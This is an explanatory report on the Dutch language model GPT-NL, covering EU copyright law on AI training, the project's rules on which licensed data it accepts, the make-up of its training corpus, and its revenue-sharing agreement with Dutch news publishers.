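# GPT-NL's licensed training data and its agreements with Dutch publishers

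## What GPT-NL is and what European copyright law allows

GPT-NL is a large language model for Dutch and English that three Dutch organisations are building with public money. They are TNO, the national institute for applied scientific research; SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch educational and research institutions; and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), which already uses language models to work through terabytes of evidence. A large language model learns to predict how a text continues by training on an enormous amount of text. Developers have mostly gathered this text from the web without asking its writers or publishers. The GPT-NL team trains only on text that is free of copyright, openly licensed, or provided by a supplier under an agreement.

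In *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model*, TNO announced in November 2023 that the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy had pledged €13.5 million for the project. About 25 people across several organisations work on it. Product manager Saskia Lensink gave that figure in TNO's February 2026 progress report, *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL*, and called the team relatively small and the budget limited.

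GPT-NL's main aim is to give the Dutch more control over AI. On its project page, *GPT-NL*, TNO argues that developing a model in the Netherlands and Europe leaves the Dutch in charge of the model, the data and the design choices, and makes them less dependent on suppliers elsewhere. The model is meant to summarise documents, rewrite them in simpler language, and answer questions from documents that the user supplies. The last task is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software looks up relevant passages in a collection and the model writes an answer from them, so the answer depends less on what the model has memorised. According to *GPT-NL* (2026), an article by the Dutch privacy organisation Privacy First, the team is targeting organisations that want to keep control of their data and AI systems, and does not present GPT-NL as a rival to the largest international models.

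### The model and its training

GPT-NL has 26 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, according to TNO's March 2026 presentation *GPT-NL*. The team wanted a model large enough for complex tasks and small enough to run efficiently. Its architecture follows Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta, but the team trained the parameters from scratch. Starting from another developer's finished model would have been far cheaper, but GPT-NL would then have inherited whatever that developer had trained on, including any copyright problems and personal data.

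The model can handle 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which is about 3,000 words. The question, the supplied documents and the answer must all fit within that limit, which is tight for a model whose main tasks are summarising documents and answering questions from them.

Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, ran on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, from 16 June to 15 December 2025. It used 88 Nvidia H100 chips in 22 machines. The model went through the data three times, at roughly a month and a half per pass, and processed about 1.8 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

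After this stage, the model is called a base model, which continues text but does not yet follow instructions. In an example from TNO's slides, the base model is asked what year *The Godfather* came out and answers 1972, then 1974, 1976, 1978 and so on. Developers usually correct this by training the model first on example instructions and answers, then on human preferences between answers, and finally on tasks whose results a computer can check. In 2025 the GPT-NL team concentrated on the first of these steps, which took about twelve hours on 32 chips.

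### Timeline and present availability

Development of GPT-NL began in 2023. In 2024 the team was bringing in suppliers of text, including KB, the national library of the Netherlands. In July 2025, a few weeks into pre-training, TNO announced in *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* that it had reached an agreement with the country's commercial news publishers. It then planned to have the model ready for first use around the end of the year.

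The first pilots started in late February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reported that five organisations were testing the beta version and that the number was to reach ten by spring. Progress seems to have been slower than planned. In June, KB announced its own study and listed three other partners with similar studies, the Ministry of the Interior and two of GPT-NL's makers, TNO and the NFI.

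According to TNO's progress report, the wider release was due in the second half of 2026, and Frank Brinkkemper, the research and development manager, mentioned the autumn. By June, KB expected the public version at the end of the year. At the end of September, Privacy First wrote that the project was looking for more partners among companies and public bodies, but gave no release date. TNO's website lists a 10 November item about a newsroom test by the publisher DPG Media. There is no sign of a public release, so GPT-NL appears to be still a beta version in early December 2026, available only to selected partners.

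The terms of GPT-NL's release are clearer than its date. Organisations will be able to use the model under what TNO calls a professional licence and run it on their own servers, and a hosted version is in preparation. Researchers will get access in the same period. TNO promises to publish the source code openly but will release the weights (the trained parameters) only under a controlled licence, because it wants to know who uses the model so that it can tell them about changes, such as a supplier withdrawing its data. The 2023 announcement spoke of an "open" language model, but these terms are much narrower than what most developers mean by that word. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes the part of the training text that anyone can already download freely.

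### Why training needs a legal basis

Copyright protects the way an author has expressed something, but not facts, ideas or the statistical patterns of a language. Training a model involves copyright even if the developer wants only those patterns, because several steps in the process make a copy. The developer has to download, store and clean each text, split it into tokens and train the model on it. Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, known as the InfoSoc Directive, gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit copying, whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. That wording leaves little room to argue that copying counts only if a human reads the copy.

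It is harder to say whether the finished model contains copies of its training texts. If it can reproduce a text nearly word for word, then in some sense the text is still inside it. In November 2025 a Munich court accepted this reasoning in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI, and treated song lyrics that the models had memorised as copies. That was a first-instance ruling in one member state, and it concerned text that the models had demonstrably reproduced. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) similarly argues that the earlier steps of training may involve reproduction under Article 2.

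A careful developer therefore needs a legal basis for every text in the collection. European law offers four.

**Public domain.** Some text was never under copyright, and some no longer is. Protection in the EU generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Libraries often know when a newspaper appeared but not when its contributors died, so it can be hard to tell whether old material is still protected. For its GPT-NL study, KB uses only material more than 140 years old. That margin allows for someone who published an article at 20 and died at 90, whose copyright would last 140 years from publication. Under Dutch law, statutes and court judgments have no copyright, however recent they are.

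A copyright owner can give everyone permission in advance by attaching a standard open licence to a work. The best-known are the Creative Commons licences. One of them, CC-BY, allows any reuse, including commercial use, as long as the user credits the author. Others add conditions, such as a ban on commercial use. A developer relying on an open licence has to check which version applies and whether the person who attached it owned the rights.

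A developer can negotiate a licence with the copyright owner that sets out what the developer may do with the text and what the owner gets in return. For recent journalism and books, this is usually the only way to get actual consent, and it is slow because the developer has to persuade each owner or association of owners.

The last route, the text and data mining exception, requires no consent. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including companies, to copy works for automated analysis. The developer must have lawful access to the work, which covers pages freely available online and material available through a subscription. It may keep the copies only as long as the analysis requires. The exception does not apply if the owner has reserved the right to such use.

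This reservation is called the opt-out. For works that are publicly available online, it must be machine-readable, for instance in a page's metadata or the website's terms and conditions, so that a program collecting pages can detect it. Owners who don't opt out keep their copyright, but they have no say in whether a developer trains on their work, and the developer need not notify or pay anyone. The opt-out also has practical limits. A newspaper can put a reservation on its own website, but not on copies of its articles that others have posted elsewhere, and a reservation made today does not remove an article from a model that finished training last year.

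Article 3 lets research organisations and heritage institutions mine text for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. TNO is a research organisation, but the rule covers copying for the purpose of research, and offering GPT-NL to banks and ministries under a professional licence would stretch that purpose considerably.

Whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models at all is disputed. Legislators drafted it before systems such as ChatGPT existed. The directive also sets a general test for its exceptions, which must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Rightholders can argue that a chatbot that competes with the newspapers it was trained on fails this test. Every licence a publisher sells for AI training slightly strengthens that argument, because it is evidence of a market that free copying would undercut.

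The best argument that the exception covers AI training comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024. Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, using state-of-the-art technology. This requirement would be odd if the exception did not apply to model developers. A separate provision requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Both obligations also apply to open-source models.

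GPT-NL very probably falls under these rules despite its modest size. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a language model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives roughly 2.8 × 10²³ for GPT-NL's 26 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. TNO can easily meet the opt-out part of the duty for text that it has licensed or that nobody owns, because it does not need the exception there.

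### The Gemini case and how settled the law is

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final word on what these directives mean, has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject is *Like Company v Google Ireland*. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of several online news portals, complains that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced and summarised substantial parts of its articles without permission, and a Hungarian court referred the case to the Court of Justice on 3 April 2025, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

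The questions go well beyond one publisher's complaint. According to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*, an account from Google's side, they include the text and data mining exception and a separate right that the 2019 directive gave press publishers over online use of their publications. That right lasts only two years from publication, so it protects recent news but not older articles.

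On 3 November 2026 the Advocate General, who advises the Court before the judges decide, found that chatbots may infringe press publishers' rights when they reuse press publications in real time, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The finding favours publishers, but it concerns what a chatbot does with an article while answering a user, which is a separate act from copying articles for training. The opinion does not bind the judges, and Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) suggested that a ruling was unlikely before 2027.

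Even the judgment may settle less than developers and publishers hope. The European Copyright Society, a group of independent scholars, accepts that the publisher's complaint is plausible but calls the reference "factually murky" and has urged the Court to be cautious because the consequences could be far-reaching. Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex followed the hearing and called one line of the Advocate General's questions "particularly problematic". The title of his *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (2026) refers to the issue at stake, which is whether the law will continue to treat the copying done to train a model separately from the text the model produces.

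Consent to train GPT-NL on a newspaper's archive does not automatically cover a public news assistant that fetches new articles and has GPT-NL summarise them. If the Court follows its Advocate General, whoever runs such a service may need a further licence, even if the model was trained lawfully.

The legal uncertainty about training mainly affects developers who rely on the Article 4 exception. A narrow ruling could remove their legal basis for using much of their data, but text with a valid licence would still be covered by that licence. In Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026), the Dutch government describes GPT-NL's data as data "for which explicit permission has been granted". This is a slight overstatement, because a seventeenth-century pamphlet is out of copyright and needs no permission, and an open licence is granted to everyone rather than to GPT-NL in particular.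 The description is right in substance for work still under copyright, where asking permission first reverses the default in Article 4. For example, if the exception covers training, a developer may copy an entire regional news site whose owner has posted no reservation, but the GPT-NL team's own rule requires the owner's agreement first.

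## Which texts GPT-NL accepts and what its training set contains

Jesse van Oort of TNO and colleagues explain in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* how the team chooses its text. A collection has to be useful for the model's main tasks and have a copyright status that allows both commercial and non-commercial use. It should not contain a large amount of harmful or biased material.

The team wants a model that interprets the documents a user supplies, so the training set need not cover everything on the web, but it does need a lot of Dutch and English. The team added German and Danish because moderate amounts of a related language can improve a model's performance in a language with little available text. It added programming code because some evidence suggests that code improves a model's reasoning as well as its coding.

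To limit harm, the team avoids sources such as Reddit and prefers text that somebody has already edited or moderated. It applies this test less strictly than the legal one. Several archive collections contain a lot of harmful content, but the team kept them because of what they record about Dutch history and culture.

### From a legal premise to licence rules

For its legal test, the team assumes that a trained model may be a derivative work of its training text, meaning a transformed version of it. Courts have not settled this question, and the team takes the cautious reading where the law is unclear. Training text changes the model's weights, so one can argue that the text survives in them in another form, and models do sometimes memorise passages.

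Most of the rules for Creative Commons text follow from that premise. A NoDerivatives licence forbids sharing altered versions of a work, so if the model is an altered version, nobody may release it. A ShareAlike licence allows altered versions but requires the same licence for them. GPT-NL would then have to carry a ShareAlike licence, and anyone who received the model could pass it on, which would defeat TNO's plan to control who gets the weights. The team therefore refuses text under either licence. It also refuses NonCommercial text because it wants to sell licences to the model.

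That leaves public domain text, CC-0 (the owner waives all rights) and CC-BY, which requires only credit. *Data Curation Pipeline* (De Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues, 2025) lists authorship among the details that the project collects with each dataset, so that it can give that credit.

There are far more licences for software than for text, and they were written for people reusing code. The team accepts four common types whose terms are easiest to apply to training: Apache 2.0, MIT, BSD (two- and three-clause) and the Unlicense.

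GPT-NL accepts Dutch court rulings because they have no copyright, and its training set includes more than 750,000 court documents from this century. It rejects Wikipedia articles, which are useful and well moderated, because Wikipedia uses a ShareAlike licence. It accepts web pages under CC-BY if the licence actually covers the text, which can be laborious to establish. It accepts recent newspaper articles only if the publisher agrees, and they go into the proprietary dataset, for which the team releases only metadata.

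The team's policy is very cautious overall, but it is oddly less strict about age. It accepts archive material that is at least 100 years old, while KB's limit is 140 years. A letter written in 1920 by someone who died in 1970 would meet the team's minimum, but it is under copyright until the end of 2040. The problem is probably small, because much of the archive text is several decades older than the minimum.

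### Finding open licences on the web

Common Crawl, a public archive of pages collected automatically from the web, is a standard source of training text. It leaves out pages behind paywalls and follows robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should avoid on a website. The GPT-NL team does not think this is enough, because no available tool detects every valid form of opt-out with an acceptable error rate. For example, a publisher's text may be in Common Crawl even if the publisher opted out in its terms and conditions.

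Other developers have the same difficulty. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026), a study of GPT-NL and other open-source projects, found that the lack of standard machine-readable opt-outs makes compliance harder.

Some website owners do give permission openly, and the Dutch Language Institute, KU Leuven and the GPT-NL project built a tool to find them, called the Common Crawl Creative Commons Corpus (C5). Earlier tools mostly searched a page's code for links to creativecommons.org, but such a link may belong to a single photograph or to an article about licensing. C5 breaks each page into its structural elements and records where a licence appears, what kind of link or tag contains it, and whether the page also has a conflicting licence. It then ranks the candidate licences, placing a licence tag in the page's metadata, for example,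 above a link in the running text.

The first release of C5 covers seven Common Crawl snapshots and eight languages. It contains 149 billion tokens, of which 2.76 billion are Dutch. GPT-NL could use even less than this, because C5 keeps duplicate pages and includes pages under licences that the team refuses.

The team wanted no false positives in its own training set, such as a site whose footer mentions CC-BY when the licence applies only to the site's icons. It first removed websites that did not have a CC-0, CC-BY or public domain mark. It then kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer, where it usually applies to the whole site. Finally, team members checked the sites with more than 250,000 words by hand and kept only those whose licence they could confirm.

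This left 37 million words, or about 0.04 billion tokens. That is roughly 1.5% of the Dutch text in C5 and about a thousandth of the Dutch text in the public corpus. The last step probably removed many sites that had a valid licence but were too small to check.

### The case for including Wikipedia

In Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), Paul Keller calls the exclusion of Wikipedia "difficult to understand". Keller writes that Dutch Wikipedia is easily the most comprehensive body of high-quality Dutch text under an open licence, and that its contributors have explicitly allowed reuse. Keller also considers it "almost certainly not true" that the ShareAlike condition would force the team to release its model openly, because the condition does not apply to model weights.

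Keller relies on *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* by Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), two legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam. Open Future's foundation funded their study, which they say they carried out independently. The ShareAlike condition applies to "adapted material", which the licence defines as material based on the original and modified in a way that needs the copyright owner's permission. They argue that a trained model is a huge collection of numbers, and that if those numbers contain no protected traces of the original text, the model is not adapted material and the condition does not apply.

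The text and data mining exception may lead to the same result, because the licence's conditions do not apply to uses the exception covers. An owner who opts out of the exception could offer new terms that permit use of the work only if the model is released under a ShareAlike licence.

Szkalej and Senftleben are more cautious about datasets. A published dataset that contains ShareAlike text may well have to keep the ShareAlike condition. GPT-NL publishes its corpus under CC-BY, so it could not simply have added Wikipedia to it. This would not stop the team from training on Wikipedia and either publishing that text separately or not republishing it at all.

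The qualification about protected traces is the best defence of the team's caution. The Munich ruling on memorised song lyrics came more than a year after the Amsterdam study. Andres Guadamuz criticised that ruling in Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Smackdown by a German Court Hints at What's Next*, partly because it seems to suggest that training on a work always leads to memorisation. Still, repeating text during training makes memorisation more likely, and the GPT-NL team repeats its Dutch text several times.

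Keller's reading of the licence is probably right for a model that has memorised little. If it is wrong, TNO would have to either release the weights under a ShareAlike licence or train again without Wikipedia. That is an unlikely but serious risk for a project with one large training run and a limited budget.

### Substitutes made with other models

The team used Wikidata, a related database under CC-0, instead of Wikipedia. Wikidata stores facts as triples, such as "Willem-Alexander – noble title – Prince of Orange". Scripts turned each triple into a Dutch sentence, in this case *Willem-Alexander heeft de titel Prins van Oranje*. These sentences were stiff and repetitive, so the team had Microsoft's language model Phi-4 rephrase them. The rephrased sentences were more varied but still worse than human writing. The team then removed trivial facts and people without a Wikipedia page, which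 left 1.3 billion tokens.

A much larger substitute came from YouTube. The team took English and Spanish transcripts of videos under CC-BY, removed markers such as "[laughter]" and translated the text into Dutch with MADLAD-400, an open translation model from Google. That added 6.2 billion tokens, more than the court rulings and parliamentary documents combined. The licence rules allow this text, although they exclude an encyclopaedia. The transcripts are automatic and often inaccurate. A sample in the project's technical documentation comes from a video about cryptocurrency price changes that also promotes an investment course.

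The team allows synthetic text only if all its facts come from a lawful source and there is little risk that the model producing it will leak its own training data. The team therefore did not ask a model to write new articles from memory. In earlier project slides, Dom described a similar rule that synthetic data would be based only on the licensed or openly licensed text.

Phi-4 and MADLAD-400 do not fully fit this policy. Their software licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, let the team use them, but Microsoft and Google did not choose the models' training data by GPT-NL's rules. If a model may be a derivative work of its training text, so may Phi-4, and Microsoft cannot waive the rights of other people whose writing it used. A chart in the project's September 2025 slides, GPT-NL (2025), seems to group "LLM-distilled" text, which one model produces to train another, with NonCommercial and NoDerivatives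 material.

The practical risk of copying looks small. A model that rewords a sentence about the Prince of Orange has little opportunity to reproduce a newspaper column, and a translation model has to stay close to the transcript. The facts and opinions in the synthetic text have a traceable source, but the Dutch phrasing comes from models whose training data the team would probably have refused. Synthetic text makes up about a fifth of the public Dutch text.

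### The size of the training set

The public corpus contains 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, and the proprietary dataset adds roughly 25 billion from the news publishers and other partners. The table combines the counts in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* and groups the smaller Dutch collections by type.

| Part of the training set | Tokens (billions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch: municipal councils and other local bodies | 14.1 | 2.6% |
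| Dutch: other government, parliament, courts and EU | 10.5 | 1.9% |
| Dutch: synthetic (YouTube and Wikidata) | 7.5 | 1.4% |
| Dutch: national library and archives | 4.1 | 0.7% |
| Dutch: education, science, web and other | 0.2 | under 0.1% |
| Dutch: licensed from publishers and other partners | about 25 | 4.6% |
| **All Dutch** | **about 61** | **11%** |
| English | 207 | 38% |
| German and Danish | 48 | 9% |
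| Code | 232 | 42% |
| **Total** | **about 549** | **100%** |

Only about one-ninth of GPT-NL's training set is Dutch, and about 40% of that Dutch text is official prose. The English part is old, since about three-quarters of it is public domain books, newspapers and other texts, and most of the rest is academic papers. Recent Dutch writing for a general audience comes mainly from the licensed part, so the newspaper archives matter out of proportion to their share of the total.

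*Training Pipeline* (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof et al., 2025) gives almost the same figures, with 61.0 billion Dutch tokens out of 549.2 billion. According to Open Future, Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the NFI's work on GPT-NL until September 2025, gives a lower estimate of under 55 billion, or around 10% of the total. He may have excluded synthetic text, without which the Dutch part is about 53.5 billion tokens, just under 10%.

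Either number is small compared with the amount of text on the web. Rijgersberg points to HPLT v3.0, an EU-funded collection of web text with more than 150 billion Dutch tokens, about two and a half times as many as GPT-NL has from all its sources. The comparison is rough, partly because the GPT-NL team counts with its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The team designed it to need fewer tokens for Dutch, so the gap in words may be somewhat smaller. But HPLT removes duplicates, while the GPT-NL team did not look for them across its collections, and the same government document may appear in two or three of them.

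The project once aimed for at least 500 billion Dutch tokens, according to Lensink's early presentation *De waarde van een Nederlands taalmodel*. The team obtained about an eighth of that.

### Repetition and personal data

To make up for the shortage, the team repeated the Dutch text during training. At the start, the team had only 21 billion Dutch tokens, under 6% of the data then available, and wanted Dutch to be a quarter of the text the model trained on. In the first pass, the model therefore trained on the Dutch text nearly seven times. The newspaper archives and other new material arrived during that pass. In each of the next two passes, the model trained on the new Dutch text 2.74 times on average, the older Dutch text once, and only about a third of the code.

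In a shorter final phase, the team favoured text it had rated as high quality, such as newspapers and council documents, over the YouTube transcripts and archives with many scanning errors. It aimed for 35% Dutch in this phase, but the token counts that de Oliveira Filho and colleagues report come to only 19%.

GPT-NL was trained on 1.98 trillion tokens in total, of which about 447 billion (23%) were Dutch. That total is a little higher than the 1.8 trillion in TNO's slides. It also explains why IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* describes a dataset of nearly two trillion tokens, though less than a third of that was unique text and the rest was repeated.

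The team also curated each collection before training. Software standardised the text, detected its language and filtered out low-quality documents, and team members looked at samples to adjust the filters. For instance, a language filter may give a Dutch dialect a low score and discard text the team wants to keep. Further steps removed harmful language, duplicates within a collection, and personal data about people who are not public figures.

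The team checked the removal of personal data by hand in 100 documents and found that the software had missed nothing personal but had replaced some harmless information. A sample of that size cannot rule out misses in as many as 3% of documents, which would be many documents across the whole corpus. Van Oort acknowledges the general problem in TNO's *Time setter story* (2026), saying that "you never get data that comes out completely clean".

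## How organisations were asked for text and how the publishers' agreement pays them

According to TNO's progress report, nobody had yet collected training data from commercial companies and public institutions together, so the GPT-NL team worked out how to ask organisations for text as it went along. The team was looking for suppliers from the start. In *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL*, Hettinga described the planned facility as "open to partners who want to contribute data and knowledge".

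The team held joint sessions for libraries, universities, media companies and heritage institutions. It explained why it was building an alternative to existing models, what would happen to the text, and why an organisation should join alongside others. The last point needed explaining because a single archive does little for a language model. Even 100 million tokens, or roughly 900 books, is only about 0.02% of GPT-NL's training set. TNO argues that a supplier's text gets most of its value from being combined with other suppliers' text. This fairly describes how training works, but the argument also suits TNO as a buyer with little money.

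According to Computable, a Dutch IT news site, a supplier that wants to join first settles the licence terms with the project, for example that the supplier remains the owner of the data. They then meet and sign a "content contributor agreement". After that, the supplier gets a secure link for sending its files, and the team removes personal data from them. In a closing conversation, the supplier can ask to join the Content Board.

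TNO set up the Content Board, a voluntary consortium of suppliers, to keep them involved after they had supplied their data. Computable described the board's task as guarding the quality and representativeness of the data. TNO promises suppliers on its project page "a voice in the future" of the model, wording that suggests the board can advise TNO but not overrule it.

### Who contributed

Early contributors included the central bank DNB, the legal consultancy ICTRecht and the archive Het Utrechts Archief. DNB supplied public information from its website, according to HSD Foundation's *DNB Contributes to Dutch Language Model GPT-NL* (2025). The national library, KB, supplied Dutch texts that are out of copyright and has been on the Content Board since 2024.

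VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, brought in Open Raadsinformatie, a search service for the meeting records of more than 300 municipalities, seven provinces and five water boards. The Open State Foundation, which works to open up government data, helped the team get public records into a usable form.

These organisations had little income to lose, since most of their text was already public. Their reasons for contributing were mainly political. KB wanted society to depend less on commercial AI companies, and VNG pointed out that municipalities often lack the money and expertise to develop a model themselves.

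Universities were a harder case because their libraries often hold texts without owning the rights to them. A student, for instance, usually owns the copyright in a master's thesis. The plenary meeting of UKB, the consortium of Dutch university libraries, asked its copyright working group to set out conditions for using theses, dissertations and articles that are not open access. The working group's advice, UKB (2025), is dated 16 December, the day after GPT-NL's pre-training ended, so any texts released as a result came too late for the first version.

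The team was still looking for text when training started. NEMO Kennislink's *Taalmodel zoekt datadonoren* ("Language model seeks data donors", 2025) appeared on 19 June, three days into pre-training. By February 2026 the team had stopped actively collecting text so it could concentrate on the pilots and the wider release. TNO planned to resume collecting for version 2.0, but invited anyone with a large dataset to get in touch in the meantime.

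### The agreement with the news publishers

On 17 July 2025, a month after training began, TNO announced that members of NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of commercial news publishers, would provide a substantial part of their archives. The articles come from more than 30 national and regional titles, and the members include DPG Media, Mediahuis, Erdee Mediagroep and *De Groene Amsterdammer*. The news agency ANP joined at the same time. The publishers and ANP together contributed more than 20 billion tokens, which TNO expected to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text. Selmar Smit, one of GPT-NL's founders, called the agreement "the biggest milestone so far" in an interview (Vels, 2025, *Founder GPT-NL*).

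TNO accepts that news publishers may have more to lose from language models than anyone else. AI services already use articles copied from the web to produce news that readers get almost free. The publishers also worried that users could get a model trained on their articles to reproduce their archives, in which case they would have helped to build a free substitute for their subscriptions.

In response, the team agreed to extra measures against technical extraction of the articles. Neither the announcement nor the progress report explains how they work. The team keeps the licensed text unpublished and controls who receives the weights, which makes an attack harder to attempt. But it also repeated the newspaper text during training, which raises the risk of memorisation. Outsiders would need to try extracting articles from the finished model to test how well it is protected.

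The publishers also had a reason to sign that had little to do with GPT-NL's income. In its proposals for party election manifestos, NDP Nieuwsmedia (2025) asked politicians to encourage a market in which AI developers pay for licences to news content, and to strengthen copyright against unauthorised use. An agreement to license news for a publicly funded model is useful evidence that such a market can exist. NDP's chair, Rien van Beemen, said the publishers were "setting a precedent".

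### What exactly was a world first

At least one news organisation had licensed its text to an AI developer before GPT-NL's agreement with the publishers. OpenAI licensed the Associated Press archive for training two years earlier, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI en The Associated Press (AP) kondigen samenwerking aan* (2023). TNO originally made a narrower claim, that private news publishers had never before worked *collectively* with an organisation developing an AI model.

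TNO's February 2026 progress report went further, describing GPT-NL as the first initiative in the world to reach agreement with "all publishers". The July announcement had said only that NDP's members represent the vast majority of Dutch news publishers. A more defensible claim is that GPT-NL was probably the first AI developer to license archives from most of a country's commercial news publishers through one collective arrangement.

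Norway is the closest comparison. Its National Library has released models in both written forms of Norwegian, trained on copyrighted newspaper text under licence, according to *Ny språkmodell trent på innhold fra norske aviser lansert* (2026) by Mediebedriftene, the Norwegian media companies' association. The release came in August 2026, more than a year after the Dutch announcement, but the library must have been negotiating well before that. Norway claims a leading role in making such models freely available, which GPT-NL does not plan to do.

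### How the revenue share works

Suppliers get a share of what customers pay for the model, but GPT-NL pays them nothing in advance. According to GPT-NL's September 2025 slides, licensing the data up front would have cost millions of euros, which the project could not afford.

The project set out the terms in its Revenue Sharing Mechanism, which Paul Keller describes in Open Future's analysis. Half of the net licence revenue, meaning licence fees after costs, goes into a common pool for the suppliers. The other half pays for the continuation of GPT-NL, and the project may not keep it as profit. Every euro of deductible costs reduces the suppliers' pool by 50 cents, so the definition of those costs matters almost as much as the percentage.

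A formula then divides the pool among the suppliers. Keller calls it "usage-based" but does not explain what counts as use. The simplest measure would be the number of the supplier's tokens the team used in training. Measuring use by the model's answers would be much harder, because an answer draws on patterns from millions of texts and nobody can reliably trace it to one supplier.

Finally, each supplier chooses between money and access to the model, including for commercial use. Access could appeal to a company such as DPG Media, which has tested GPT-NL in its newsroom, but it is worth little to an archive that has no use for a language model.

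The following example uses invented figures. Suppose GPT-NL earns €1 million in net licence revenue in a year, only the 25 billion licensed tokens count, and the pool is divided by tokens. Each million tokens then earns €20.

| Invented example | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net licence revenue | €1,000,000 |
| Continuation of GPT-NL | €500,000 |
| Suppliers' pool | €500,000 |
| News publishers and ANP together (20 billion tokens) | €400,000 |
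| One large publisher (3 billion tokens) | €60,000 |
| One small supplier (50 million tokens) | €1,000 |
| One 600-word article | about €0.016 |

A different formula could change these amounts considerably, for instance by giving recent journalism more weight than old announcements, but it could not enlarge the pool. GPT-NL has no general release yet, so the publishers have probably received little or nothing.

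### Leaving a trained model

TNO originally planned to let suppliers join and leave whenever they wanted, but this proved impractical. Training on a newspaper's archive slightly changes parameters throughout the model, and those parameters also reflect everything else in the training set. Even after deleting the newspaper's files from its servers, the team cannot isolate and delete their contribution to the model. Researchers have developed methods for removing the influence of particular texts from a model, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

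Training the model again without a supplier's text is certain to remove it. But GPT-NL's pre-training took six months, so the team cannot repeat it each time a supplier withdraws permission. The team would also have to make sure that every customer replaced the old version, including those running it on their own servers.

TNO therefore offers two options for suppliers that want to leave. It can take measures to keep the supplier's content from reappearing in the model's output, or it can keep paying the supplier until TNO launches a new version of the model. TNO says it wants to avoid a "Hotel California" feeling, after the Eagles song about a hotel that guests can never leave. The project publishes these exit rules, which apply to every licence agreement.

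TNO presents these as alternatives, which suggests that a supplier choosing the first may lose its payments even though its text still influences the model. The first option also depends on customers installing the output filter. The second could last a long time, because TNO had not resumed active collection for version 2.0 when it described the arrangement. A publisher that signs is in effect committing its archive for the life of version 1.0, even if it later changes its mind.

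### Half of a small income

Keller mainly objects that the revenue share is worth only as much as the model's sales. If GPT-NL cannot compete, he writes in Open Future's analysis, the publishers will receive "50% of next to nothing". He also doubts the model's quality, but sales could be low even if the model is good, because GPT-NL is aimed at a limited group of Dutch organisations and free models are available to anyone with the hardware to run them.

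Norway is an example of how publishers might be paid before any sales. Its National Library is paying newspapers 45 million kroner, roughly €4 million, for using their historical content, according to Mediebedriftene's *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026). The money was ready for distribution in November 2026. GPT-NL would need about €8 million in net licence revenue for its suppliers to receive as much. The comparison is rough because the amounts of text may differ, but the Norwegian newspapers get a known sum and carry none of the commercial risk.

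The Dutch publishers' best reply is that they gave up very little. They had already produced the articles, and suppliers keep ownership of their text, so the publishers can presumably license the same archives to other developers. They are still looking for other arrangements. *Na Mediahuis treedt ook DPG Media toe tot de SPUR-coalitie* (de Goeij, 2026) reports that DPG Media followed Mediahuis into an international publishers' coalition on usage rights in October 2026. If the agreement with GPT-NL helps the publishers get better terms from a much richer company, it may pay off even if GPT-NL earns almost nothing.

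However, the next developer could also cite the publishers' willingness to hand over decades of archives without upfront payment as a precedent for the same terms. The publishers can answer that they made an exception for a non-profit project with a small public budget, and they would be wise to say so in every later negotiation.

### Whether journalists get a share

The Auteursbond, the Dutch authors' union, has a different objection. According to Open Future, the union considers it unclear whether and how journalists and other writers whose articles are licensed will be paid. TNO's own wording leaves this unclear. On its project page, TNO promises that part of the revenue "flows back to the creators", and in the project's slides it argues that journalists should be paid for their work. But in the same slides it promises the money to "the owners of the data", which for the newspapers means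 the publishers.

Under Dutch law, an employer normally holds the copyright in what its staff write, so a staff journalist has no automatic claim to part of a licence fee. Freelancers own their copyright unless they have transferred it, and their contracts determine what a publisher may do with their articles. A contract from the 1990s is unlikely to mention training a language model. If it does not cover this use, the publisher may have had no right to license the articles for it, and GPT-NL's claim to have permission for them would be weaker.

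Since June 2022, the law has required publishers to tell freelancers and other authors who have licensed work to them, at least once a year, how they have used the work, what income it produced and what payment they owe. The journalists' union NVJ has drafted a letter reminding publishers of this duty. The law has exceptions, but it seems intended to cover income from AI licences. Authors can also claim extra payment if their original fee was far too low compared with what the work later earned, though GPT-NL would have to become very successful before such a claim was worth making.

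At the invented example's rate of 1.6 cents an article, a freelancer with 1,000 articles in the archive would be due €16 even if the publisher passed on everything. Working out individual shares would probably cost more than the payments themselves. It would be more practical to set up a fund for journalists or pay through a collecting society, which collects and distributes fees for many authors. Publishers could also agree a percentage with the unions.

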